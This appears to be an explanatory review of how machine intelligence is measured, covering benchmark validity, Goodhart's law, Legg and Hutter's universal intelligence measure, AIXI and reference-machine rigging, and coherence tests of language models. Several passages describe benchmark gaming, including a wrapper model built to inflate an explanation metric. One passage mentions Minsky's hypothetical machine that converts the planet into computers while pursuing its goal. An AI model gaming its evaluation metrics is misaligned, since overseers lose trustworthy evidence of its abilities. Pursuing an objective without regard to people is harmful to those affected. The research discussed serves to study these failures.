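# Benchmark Scores and Rational Choice as Measures of Machine Intelligence, and How They Are Gamed

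## What it means to measure intelligence with a score

Researchers, companies and regulators judge how intelligent an AI system is mainly by two kinds of measure. The first is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. The second, from economics and decision theory, treats intelligence as rational choice, so a system counts as more intelligent the better it picks the actions that bring the most reward. Both turn a vague quality into a number that people can use to make decisions. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by staff of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, expect benchmarks to be central in deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act.

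No tool measures intelligence directly, the way a ruler measures length. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats this as the basic difference between benchmarks and ordinary measuring tools. Psychologists use the term "construct" for an attribute that no one can observe and that a test must measure through observable behaviour. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim that it measures its construct. The idea comes from psychological testing, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalised it, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recounts.

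### From construct to claim

Suppose someone builds a benchmark of 100 arithmetic word problems. In a typical problem, a baker packs 12 rolls to a tray, fills 7 trays and sells 50 rolls, and the model has to work out how many are left. A model gets 92 of the 100 right, and its developer announces that the model "reasons well". Getting from problems like this one to the developer's claim takes several steps, and any of them can fail.

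Researchers have documented fairly well how often benchmarks fail in practice. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. The experts looked at what each benchmark's builders claimed to measure, which tasks and scoring rules they used, and what they concluded.

The builder first has to choose the construct. "Reasoning" could mean drawing valid conclusions from premises, planning several moves ahead, or weighing evidence. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish between the loose everyday concept, an explicit definition of it, the test, and the individual measurements the test yields. They object that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose concept to the test. Bean and colleagues found a definition in 78.2%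 of the benchmarks, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Suppose the builder settles on "working out a conclusion from stated facts in several steps".

The task also has to require that ability and little else. The baker problem requires some English and multiplication too. A model might reason correctly but get 12 × 7 wrong, or it might have seen so many problems with the same structure that it fills in the numbers without reasoning. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems, has the same difficulty. Its creators said that its problems test both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and they gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not affect the result. Bean and colleagues would go further and let models answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 − 50, which the scoring software then evaluates.

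The score's meaning also depends on the data. The 100 problems are a sample of all the word problems anyone could write, and the score carries over to the rest only if the sample resembles them, which many samples don't. In the same review, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from whatever datasets were convenient, and another 27% took some of them that way. Questions from an exam that bans calculators, for instance, use numbers that examiners chose to make the arithmetic easy, so success on them is a poor guide to arithmetic with large, awkward numbers. The problems must be new to the model as well. If they were in its training data (contamination), the model may be repeating memorized answers. When researchers wrote fresh questions in the style of GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues read as a likely sign of contamination.

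The metric is the rule that turns answers into marks. The obvious rule for word problems is exact match, which requires the final number to equal the one in the answer key, and 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least in part. Exact match ignores how the model reached its answer. A model that adds the wrong quantities and happens to get 34 receives the mark, while one that reasons correctly but writes "thirty-four" may not. The marks are evidence of reasoning only if right answers come mostly from right reasoning, which somebody has to check.

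A score of 92% on 100 problems has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 96%, so a rival model that scores 88% could easily be just as good. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

The last step is to make a claim based on the score. "It got 92 of these problems right" is a fact. "It can solve grade-school word problems" goes a little further, and most of the conditions above are there to support it. "It reasons well" also covers contracts, diagnoses and travel plans, none of which the benchmark tests. Bean and colleagues similarly conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but that its validity is unclear when people use it to measure logical reasoning in general. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, also treat scores as useful evidence that still has to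 be interpreted.

### Kinds of validity

Checking the whole chain at once is hard, so psychologists break construct validity into narrower checks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, who compare AI benchmarks with IQ tests, describe several. Four of them come up constantly in arguments about AI:

- Content validity: does the test fit the construct as theory defines it, and cover its important parts? A test of reasoning that contains only arithmetic has a problem here.
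- Convergent validity: do the scores agree with other accepted measures of the same construct? Models that do well on the word problems should also do well on logic puzzles.
- Predictive validity: do the scores go along with outcomes that ought to depend on the construct? High scorers should make fewer mistakes when a firm later puts them to work on its accounts.
- Ecological validity: does the performance carry over to real settings? A model that handles the baker should also handle a customer's rambling email about a wrong invoice.

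Discriminant validity, the counterpart of convergent validity, requires that a test's scores agree less well with tests of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both checks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, set aside eight with unusable results, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but for the most part they didn't. On individual questions, a statistical model with one ability per AI system predicted right and wrong answers about as well as one with separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge.

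Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, having the same format (such as multiple choice) predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept.

BBQ, one of the benchmarks in the study, shows that a benchmark's label can mislead. It tests for social bias with questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that simply reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues caution that a single general ability may improve performance on everything, in which case tests of different skills would rank models alike even if each test were sound. Their result is therefore a reason to doubt that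 a "reasoning" score and a "knowledge" score provide separate information, but a much weaker reason to think that the scores measure nothing.

Predictive and ecological evidence is harder to find. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Critics of using professional exams to test AI similarly point out that lawyers don't spend their working days answering bar-exam questions.

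Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that calling something intelligent both describes and praises it. Whoever chooses the tasks for an intelligence test is therefore also deciding which abilities deserve praise, and that decision can't be made by statistics alone.

### Intelligence as rational choice

One way round the quarrel over which abilities count is to ignore the list of abilities and look at success. On this view an intelligent agent is one that is good at getting what it is after, whatever that is. The standard tool for making this exact is expected utility: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. For an action a with possible outcomes o,

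EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome.

Suppose Ana can have £40 for certain or toss a fair coin for £100 on heads and nothing on tails. If every pound is worth the same to her, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is more than 40, so she should toss. But if she needs £40 for the last train home, she might value £40 at 9, £100 at 10 and nothing at 0. The toss then has an expected utility of 5, which is less than 9, so she should take the £40. The theory allows either set of values, so either choice can be rational.

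A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, given what it knows. If Ana has good grounds to think that the coin lands heads 95% of the time, the toss is worth 9.5 to her even with the train to catch, so tossing is the rational choice. It remains rational if the coin later turns out to be fair, because rationality depends on what she knew when she chose.

"Rationalist measure" here means any measure that equates intelligence with rational choice in this sense. The term does not refer to rationalism in philosophy, the doctrine that reason is a more basic source of knowledge than the senses, or to the online community whose members call themselves rationalists.

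A rationalist measure needs a chain from construct to claim, as the word problems do. Somebody has to choose the situations in which the agent acts and decide what earns reward. That reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. An agent's score across 50 video games measures its skill at scoring points in those games, and whether that skill amounts to intelligence depends on the games and on what earns points.

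### When a measure becomes a target

The example has so far left out that people try very hard to raise scores like the 92%. The best-known warning about what happens when they do comes from monetary policy. Britain's monetary authorities adopted a new approach in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries were then looking for a measure of the money supply that they could steer to control inflation, and each chose the one with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

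At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that any such pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He seems not to have meant it as a law. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a banking blog, describes the line as a humorous throwaway based on only limited observation.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion by studying social programmes. He argued that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what they wanted to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. They defended this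 by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and that they had achieved it.

According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, Campbell observed people exploiting a metric, whereas Goodhart observed an inference about a system failing once the rules changed. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* notes that credit for these ideas is disputed, and versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969.

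The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the spread of auditing in British universities, on page 308 according to Parker, Parsons and Azevedo in *Goodhart's Law*. Her paper cites Keith Hoskin, whose version was "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Both are blunter than Goodhart, who described only a tendency. His caution seems wiser, since proxies fail in different ways and to different degrees. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into types.

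### Improvement and gaming

Aiming at a score can be legitimate, as when a pupil learns arithmetic to prepare for an exam. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues write in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) that benchmarks seldom capture everything people care about, but that big gains on a well-designed one should at least bring useful technical progress. That is a sensible standard, and training a model on a wide range of word problems until it can solve new ones meets it. Gaming means raising a score without improving the ability behind it, such as by giving a model the answer key to the 100 problems so that it scores 100%.

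Hsia and colleagues then showed how badly a respected metric can do by this standard. They studied methods meant to explain a language model's classification of a text by highlighting the words that mattered most. A metric called comprehensiveness scores the highlighting by taking the model's confidence in its classification of the full text and subtracting its confidence after the highlighted words are deleted. If the classification depended on those words, confidence should fall sharply. In the paper's example, a model is 0.7 confident that a film review is positive and 0.4 confident without the highlighted words, so the score is 0.3.

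A text with words missing looks odd, so a program can learn to spot one. The researchers wrapped the original model in such a program. The wrapper passed ordinary reviews on to the original model, so the verdicts and highlighting stayed the same, but it returned a confidence of zero for any review whose highlighted words had been deleted. That raises the score in the example from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest possible. On a set of real film reviews, one highlighting method's score rose from 0.18 to 0.89 without any change in its explanations. Words highlighted at random scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than the 0.38 that the best genuine method scored without it.

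Many cases are less clear. After Texarkana, educators kept arguing about whether it was acceptable to coach pupils on similar questions from other tests, and AI developers face the same question when they train on close imitations of a benchmark. Testing a model on new problems by a different author is a better guide than intent, because developers can train a model on test questions by accident. If the model still shows the gain on the new problems, at least some of it was real.

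A score can also mislead when nobody has gamed it. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and its performance fell by more than 20% once researchers removed the images that contained them. A rule against cheating would not have prevented this. We therefore need to ask what the standard measures of machine intelligence capture, separately from what happens to them once they become targets.

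## Intelligence defined as maximising expected reward

Early AI researchers mostly judged a program's thinking by the standards of logic. In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, proposed that a program should take any action it believes is certain to achieve one of its goals. Few actions in the real world are certain to succeed, and a goal alone doesn't determine how to make trade-offs. A program whose only goal is to get a passenger to the airport has no reason to prefer a safe route to a dangerous one. Economists already had a theory that handled both uncertainty and trade-offs, and AI researchers gradually adopted it.

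### From economics to AI

The economic theory starts with preferences. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, argued that economics deserved as large a role in AI as logic, and set out the theory's minimum requirements for an agent. Given any two options, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent, and it can't prefer each to the other. If it likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, it must like tea at least as much as water. When preferences over a set of options meet these conditions, we can number the options so that a higher number always means a preferred option. The numbers only rank the options, so an option with a 10 isn't twice as good as one with a 5.

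To choose between risky options, an agent needs numbers that also show how much better one option is than another. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get these numbers from an agent's choices among gambles. When Ana needed her train fare, she valued £40 at 9 on a scale from 0 for nothing to 10 for £100, so she would be equally happy with £40 for certain or a 90% chance of £100.

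Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility if its choices among gambles meet a few conditions. One condition is that if Ana prefers tea to coffee, she should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. Researchers can test an agent's rationality by checking whether its choices meet such conditions, and they now do this with language models.

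An agent can choose rationally without calculating anything. Doyle compares a fixed rule with a stopped clock, which is right twice a day, because a choice is rational if it happens to be the best available, however the agent arrived at it. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion may be choosing well without much thought. This definition suited AI because it let researchers judge a machine by what it did.

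An agent that tries to work out the best choice may face an enormous calculation. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, raised this objection to economics in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes "bounded rationality" as his shorthand for replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with agents whose information and computing power are limited. Much of Simon's work was on "satisficing", in which the agent sets a standard and stops at the first option that meets it. A house seller might take the first offer above £300,000 without estimating what every later buyer would pay.

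### Russell's four kinds of rationality

Simon had described how limited agents get by, but not how to design one. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* took up that problem by comparing four goals a designer might have. To see how these goals differ, suppose a chess computer has one minute for each move.

A perfectly rational machine would play the move with the highest expected utility the instant its turn came. No machine can do this outside trivial settings, because computing which move to choose takes time.

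A program with calculative rationality would eventually find the move that was right when it started thinking. A program that searched every line of play to the end would qualify, but it might take 10^50 times too long. Russell and Subramanian thought that AI theorists had settled for this standard, and that this was why people who built working systems often ignored the theory and relied on trial and error.

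Metalevel rationality takes into account the time that thinking takes. The computer would examine whichever lines of play led to the best move it could find within its minute. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed a similar idea, which he called "type II rationality". But deciding which lines to examine is also a calculation, and often a harder one than choosing the move.

Bounded optimality is a property of the whole program, where the other three concern single decisions. A computer with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs. If we could try all of them in the situations that the computer will face, one program (or a few that tie) would do best on average:

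p* = the program p in L(M) with the highest V(p, M, E)

Here L(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(p, M, E) is the expected utility of running p on M in the environments E. A bounded-optimal chess program will sometimes blunder, because it only has to do better overall than any other program that could run on the same hardware.

Stuart Russell preferred this standard because it always has a solution. He explained in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that there is no answer to what an agent should do when it can't calculate the right action, but there is an answer to which program it should have. He and Subramanian constructed such programs for a simple class of machines and illustrated them with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility.

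Limits can also change the best strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did. If players with unlimited reasoning both know how many rounds they will play, the only stable outcome is betrayal. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem that players with small enough memories can settle into something close to cooperation.

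Bounded optimality makes more sense as a goal for designers than as a scale of intelligence, because the best possible program for a pocket calculator is just as bounded optimal as the best possible program for a supercomputer.

The wider idea of the rational agent spread through teaching. When Russell began writing a textbook, the existing ones treated language, search and game playing as separate subjects. He and Peter Norvig organised theirs, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, around rational agents, and matched each technique to particular assumptions about the environment. Search algorithms, for example, suit environments that the agent can fully observe, where actions have predictable results and no other agent is acting. The book came out in late 1994. In *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, an undergraduate thesis that argues against the book's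 definition, Guan reports that at least 1,500 schools in 134 countries or regions had adopted the book by 2022.

Russell himself later worried about where the agent's objective comes from. In his 2017 account, he recalls the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that anyone who puts a purpose into a machine had better be sure it is the purpose they want. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, gave the example of a machine told to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, which would turn the whole planet into computing equipment. Making such a machine better at maximising its objective would make the result worse. Doyle had already noted that a designer's error could leave an artificial agent with preferences that its designer doesn't share. Russell has since argued that machines should stay uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from them, rather than pursue fixed objectives.

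### Legg and Hutter's measure

None of this gives a number for comparing a chess computer with a dog or a chatbot. Legg and Hutter set out to provide one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected experts' definitions of intelligence, summarised them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

The definition places an agent in a loop that is also used in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from reward. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Chess, a maze or an exam can fit into the same loop.

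The agent's success in an environment is its expected total reward, V. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds their totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 rounds they are 900 and 936. Legg and Hutter didn't want the definition to depend on a choice of how much future rewards count. They therefore allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which keeps V between 0 and 1.

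The definition includes every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests depend on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next number. Simple environments get more weight so that an agent that expects simple rules will do well on average.

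K, the Kolmogorov complexity, makes "simple" exact. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop prints it. A trillion random coin flips will almost certainly have a very high K, because no program much shorter than the list itself can reproduce them. Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−K), so one more bit of program halves its weight. The full measure is

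Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all the environments in the set. The coding of the programs ensures that the weights add up to no more than 1.

Legg and Hutter checked whether the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, because it can only play chess, and chess is a single environment that takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions paid off would score higher. This ranking is reasonable for a measure of general ability, but it means that great skill in one difficult field adds very little to the score. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a human would score.

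### A worked example

Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y, whose shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in X and 0.2 in Y, and agent B earns 0.6 in X and 1.0 in Y.

A's score is 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119.

B's score is 0.6/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.106.

A comes out ahead, although B earned more reward in total, because A did better in the simpler environment.

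But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for noughts and crosses needs only a few bits to describe that game. In place of a language, the formal theory uses a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Another reference machine might swap the two lengths, so that X needs 5 bits and Y needs 3.

| Program lengths | A's score | B's score | Leader |
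|---|---|---|---|
| X 3 bits, Y 5 bits | 0.119 | 0.106 | A |
| X 5 bits, Y 3 bits | 0.053 | 0.144 | B |

Neither agent has changed its behaviour, but B now wins easily.

An environment's weight depends on the choice of reference machine. Any such machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to K. Mathematicians usually regard this as harmless because it hardly matters for a string whose K is in the billions, but a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking could change, and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was itself simple.

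### AIXI, and why nobody can compute the score

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest possible score. At each step, it weights every environment in the set by combining the environment's starting weight, 2^(−K), with how well that environment fits everything seen so far. It then works through every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI scores highest by construction, provided that it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence that the measure is right.

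Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score, because no program can compute K in general. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) explains why. To find the shortest program that prints a certain string, we could run all the short programs and see which ones print it. Suppose a 20-bit program prints the string while a 12-bit program is still running. The 12-bit program might eventually print the same string or might run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell us which. We can therefore keep finding shorter programs without ever knowing that we have found the shortest.

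Legg and Hutter were offering a definition of intelligence and left the practical test for later. They defended this choice with an example of how a test can be gamed. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of statistical tests, someone could design a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore preferred to define the concept in full and accept that every test falls short of it.

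Any workable version would be a benchmark again, because it would have to run the agent in a finite sample of environments. It would also need a substitute for K that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Legg and Hutter warn that if testers worked through the programs in order of length, they would have to reset the agent each time, or it could "cheat" by learning the order.

### Rigging the reference machine

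Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine matters far more than the 2007 paper had suggested. They proved that any computable policy, meaning any rule for acting that a program can follow, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine, and that AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum under another.

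Making AIXI look stupid is the easier half. An AIXI built for an ordinary reference machine has some first action, say "left". In one possible environment, going left first brings zero reward forever, and any other first move brings the maximum reward forever. Leike and Hutter allow a somewhat wider family of weights than 2^(−K), so a reference machine can give this environment 99% of the weight. This AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99.

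An arbitrary policy can be made to look highly intelligent with what is called a dogmatic prior. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to the possible environments before it has seen anything. The construction starts with a bad policy, such as one for predicting a string of bits that gets only every third bit right. It then adds an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. The prior gives that environment about 100 times the combined weight of all the normal ones.

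An AIXI with these weights keeps following the policy because it expects a reward of about 1/3 for doing so. If it tries anything else, it expects a 99% chance of getting nothing, so its expected reward is below 0.01. The threatening environment and the normal ones look identical to an agent that obeys, so it never learns that the threat isn't real. It continues to get a third of the bits right, when tossing a coin would get half. It would stop obeying only if it came to expect almost no reward from it.

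The same weights can also be used to measure intelligence. On this reference machine, the best possible agent copies the bad policy for as long as the reward matters, so the bad policy scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter point out that this policy could be "do nothing".

Hibbard had proved a related result in 2009. For any environment and any margin of error, however small, some reference machine puts every agent's score within that margin of half its reward in that environment. If the environment is chess, Deep Blue outscores the crude learner that beat it before.

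Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid the bias of IQ tests, whose designers decide which kinds of problem to include and how much each one counts. Their measure includes every computable environment, so nobody has to select the problems, but the choice of reference machine still determines how much each one counts.

### Possible repairs

One answer is to find a natural reference machine and rule out the contrived ones. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's own complexity. Markus Müller let universal machines simulate one another at random, with short translation programs more likely than long ones, to see which machines the process favoured in the long run. He found that the process never reaches a stable distribution over machines.

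Leike and Hutter consider another test, which would accept a machine only if short translators exist in both directions between it and some standard machine. The choice of standard machine would still need to be justified, and the test might not exclude the worst cases. By their estimates, running the ordinary machine's programs on a dogmatic one can take as few as 7 extra bits, and the translator in the other direction gets longer as the favoured policy gets more complex. "Do nothing" is a very simple policy, so a limit on translator length would be least effective at excluding the machines that produce the silliest rankings.

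The dogmatic prior depends on punishment that lasts forever, so another repair is to restrict the environments to those where the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter note that in such environments, an agent that maximises expected reward and looks far enough ahead eventually does as well as possible, whatever its prior. But some real mistakes are permanent, and avoiding them is a large part of acting intelligently.

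Hibbard proposes restricting the theory to finite environments, arguing that the observable universe can hold no more than about 10^120 bits of information. An agent could then, in principle, compute the most probable model of its environment. The weights would still be arbitrary, however, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

The remaining option, which seems the most defensible, is to accept that the measure is relative, as Leike and Hutter conclude about AIXI. We would always report a score with the name of its reference machine, just as 92% means little until we know which benchmark it came from. The theorem shows that some reference machines give absurd rankings, but not that sensible ones rank capable agents very differently. Nobody has proved that their rankings are similar, either.

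### Other objections

Even with a sensible reference machine, a few simple environments could determine nearly all of the score. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet the score depends almost completely on the rest. An environment with a K of 100 has a weight of about 8 × 10^(−31).

Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because whenever infinitely many weights have a finite total, a finite number of them make up nearly all of it. Simple environments can also be hard. The rules of Go fit into a short program, but people took centuries to learn to play it well. Legg and Hutter make the opposite point with an enormously complex environment that is trivially easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. So the weighting doesn't reduce the measure to a test of easy tasks. But the formula gives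 no reason to think that those short programs have much in common with the work people want from machines.

Alexander proposes replacing the weights with an election in which each environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward there. Because there are infinitely many environments, the election needs a rule for which groups of them count as a majority. Suitable rules exist, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can write one down explicitly unless it lets a single environment decide every election. The method is therefore impractical for ranking real systems, though it is useful for proving theorems about intelligence.

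Another worry is that an agent could score well without any intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Leike and Hutter show that a table of AIXI's actions over a long enough initial period would score almost as well as AIXI. Legg and Hutter reply that how an agent works doesn't matter if it can succeed in a huge range of environments. This is a fair answer for their measure, because the table would be impossibly large, but not for a fixed benchmark, where a table of answers to 100 word problems has only 100 lines.

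Guan gives the example of someone who makes a fortune because local house prices happen to rise. Legg and Hutter's definition can account for luck because it averages over many environments. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player says yes. The player doesn't know that the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no to that note and survive, but the same habit would lose money in most other games.

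The measure also doesn't assess whether a goal is worth pursuing, so Minsky's pi machine could score very well. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) objects that if rationality just means maximising utility, nobody could act rationally but unethically. That argument works only if utility means moral good. In the economic theory it doesn't, so a careful burglar can be perfectly rational. Legg and Hutter want to measure how capable a machine is, so it makes sense to leave its goals out, as long as nobody reads a high score as a sign that the machine is safe or useful.

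Reward may leave out things that people value in intelligence. Legg and Hutter say that creativity, emotion and consciousness count only if they affect performance. They also ignore how much computation a system uses, arguing that we wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The AI researcher François Chollet does include a different kind of efficiency, defining intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills.

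Attitudes to risk also complicate this definition. Alexander compares an agent that keeps playing forever with a copy that stops once its total reward reaches 1. If environments can take reward away, which agent is more intelligent depends on how much we dislike risk. He limits his account to "pragmatic intelligence" in well-defined tasks and warns that applying it to people could be dangerous.

The 2018 article makes a better case when it discusses the economists' conditions on preferences. It argues that calling them the whole of human rationality would change the meaning of "rationality" beyond recognition. Ana could rank tea above coffee and coffee above water all her life without breaking any of the conditions, and still be unable to give a reason for her ranking.

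## Testing language models for consistent beliefs and choices

Nobody can compute an agent's Legg-Hutter score, but it is fairly easy to test an agent for coherence, meaning consistency among its beliefs or choices, whether or not those are accurate or good. Economists have long tested shoppers this way, and researchers now test language models. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of the field, points out that in economics "rational" has come to mean much the same as "consistent".

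A coherence test needs no answer key. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of a dry day, at least one figure must be wrong, whatever the weather turns out to be. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that such tests can also be exhaustive. Mathematicians have proved that a set of answers meets certain conditions if and only if some set of probabilities, or some utility function, could have produced it. A model whose answers meet all the conditions has therefore passed every possible test of this kind on those answers.

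### Choices among gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rests on four conditions. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote questions to test each of them:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. The researchers asked models to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then asked again with the options in reverse order. A model fails if its choice changes or if it calls the options incomparable.
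- Transitivity: preferences must not run in a circle. One set of questions compares telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while the person dies, and telling a truth that leads to the death.
- Continuity: if an agent prefers $30 to $20 and $20 to $10, some gamble between $30 and $10 must be exactly as good as $20. The chance of winning $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and the model should switch from the $20 to the gamble only once.
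- Independence: a model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, if it gets $10 the rest of the time in both cases.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering met the conditions more often than models that answered at once, and this held across several families of models. This is partly because written working helps with arithmetic. In the continuity and independence questions, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain, because the researchers needed to know in advance which outcomes it preferred. A model with that instruction only has to work out that the gamble beats $20 once the chance of $30 passes 50%. But Tak and colleagues also gave reasoning models gambles with no stated goal, and the models still tended to choose the option that paid more on average, so they weren't only following the instruction.

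Models that did well on these questions did not always do well on other choices. Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell a mug or a notebook, and the highest price they would pay for the same item. People usually ask for more than they would pay. The models offered to pay more than they asked, which is worse because it exposes them to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them with the same goods and less money. If a model will sell its mug for $5 and buy it back for $7, a trader can make $2 a round until the model runs out of money.

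A model can also look rational by accident. In another experiment, models bet on drawing a red ball from one of two urns. One urn held equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other held an unknown mix. Most models nearly always chose the urn with the known mix. One version of Olmo 3, a small model that answered without reasoning, seemed to have no preference between the urns, but it was largely following the order in which the options appeared.

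Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked at this kind of sensitivity more closely. They offered twelve models investment portfolios with a stated expected return and risk, and required each model to answer immediately with a single letter. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than another, all twelve models always preferred it. Their rankings were also seldom circular, with transitivity scores between 0.857 and 1.

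The models did much worse when the researchers changed something that shouldn't matter. If A and B are the same portfolio, a model should give each letter half of its probability, but six of the twelve models scored below 0.01 out of 1 on this test. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both originals changed how strongly models preferred one of those two over the other. Scores on that test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

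Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored highest on both tests but had the weakest preferences: a given difference in value between two portfolios changed its choice probabilities less than any other model's. Among the seven models whose internal scores the researchers could read, the ranking on the added-portfolio test is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by strength of preference. A model that ignored the portfolios and tossed a coin would score a perfect 1 on both tests, since neither labels nor extra options affect a coin. It would fail the comparison with a plainly worse portfolio, so the scores are meaningful only when read together.

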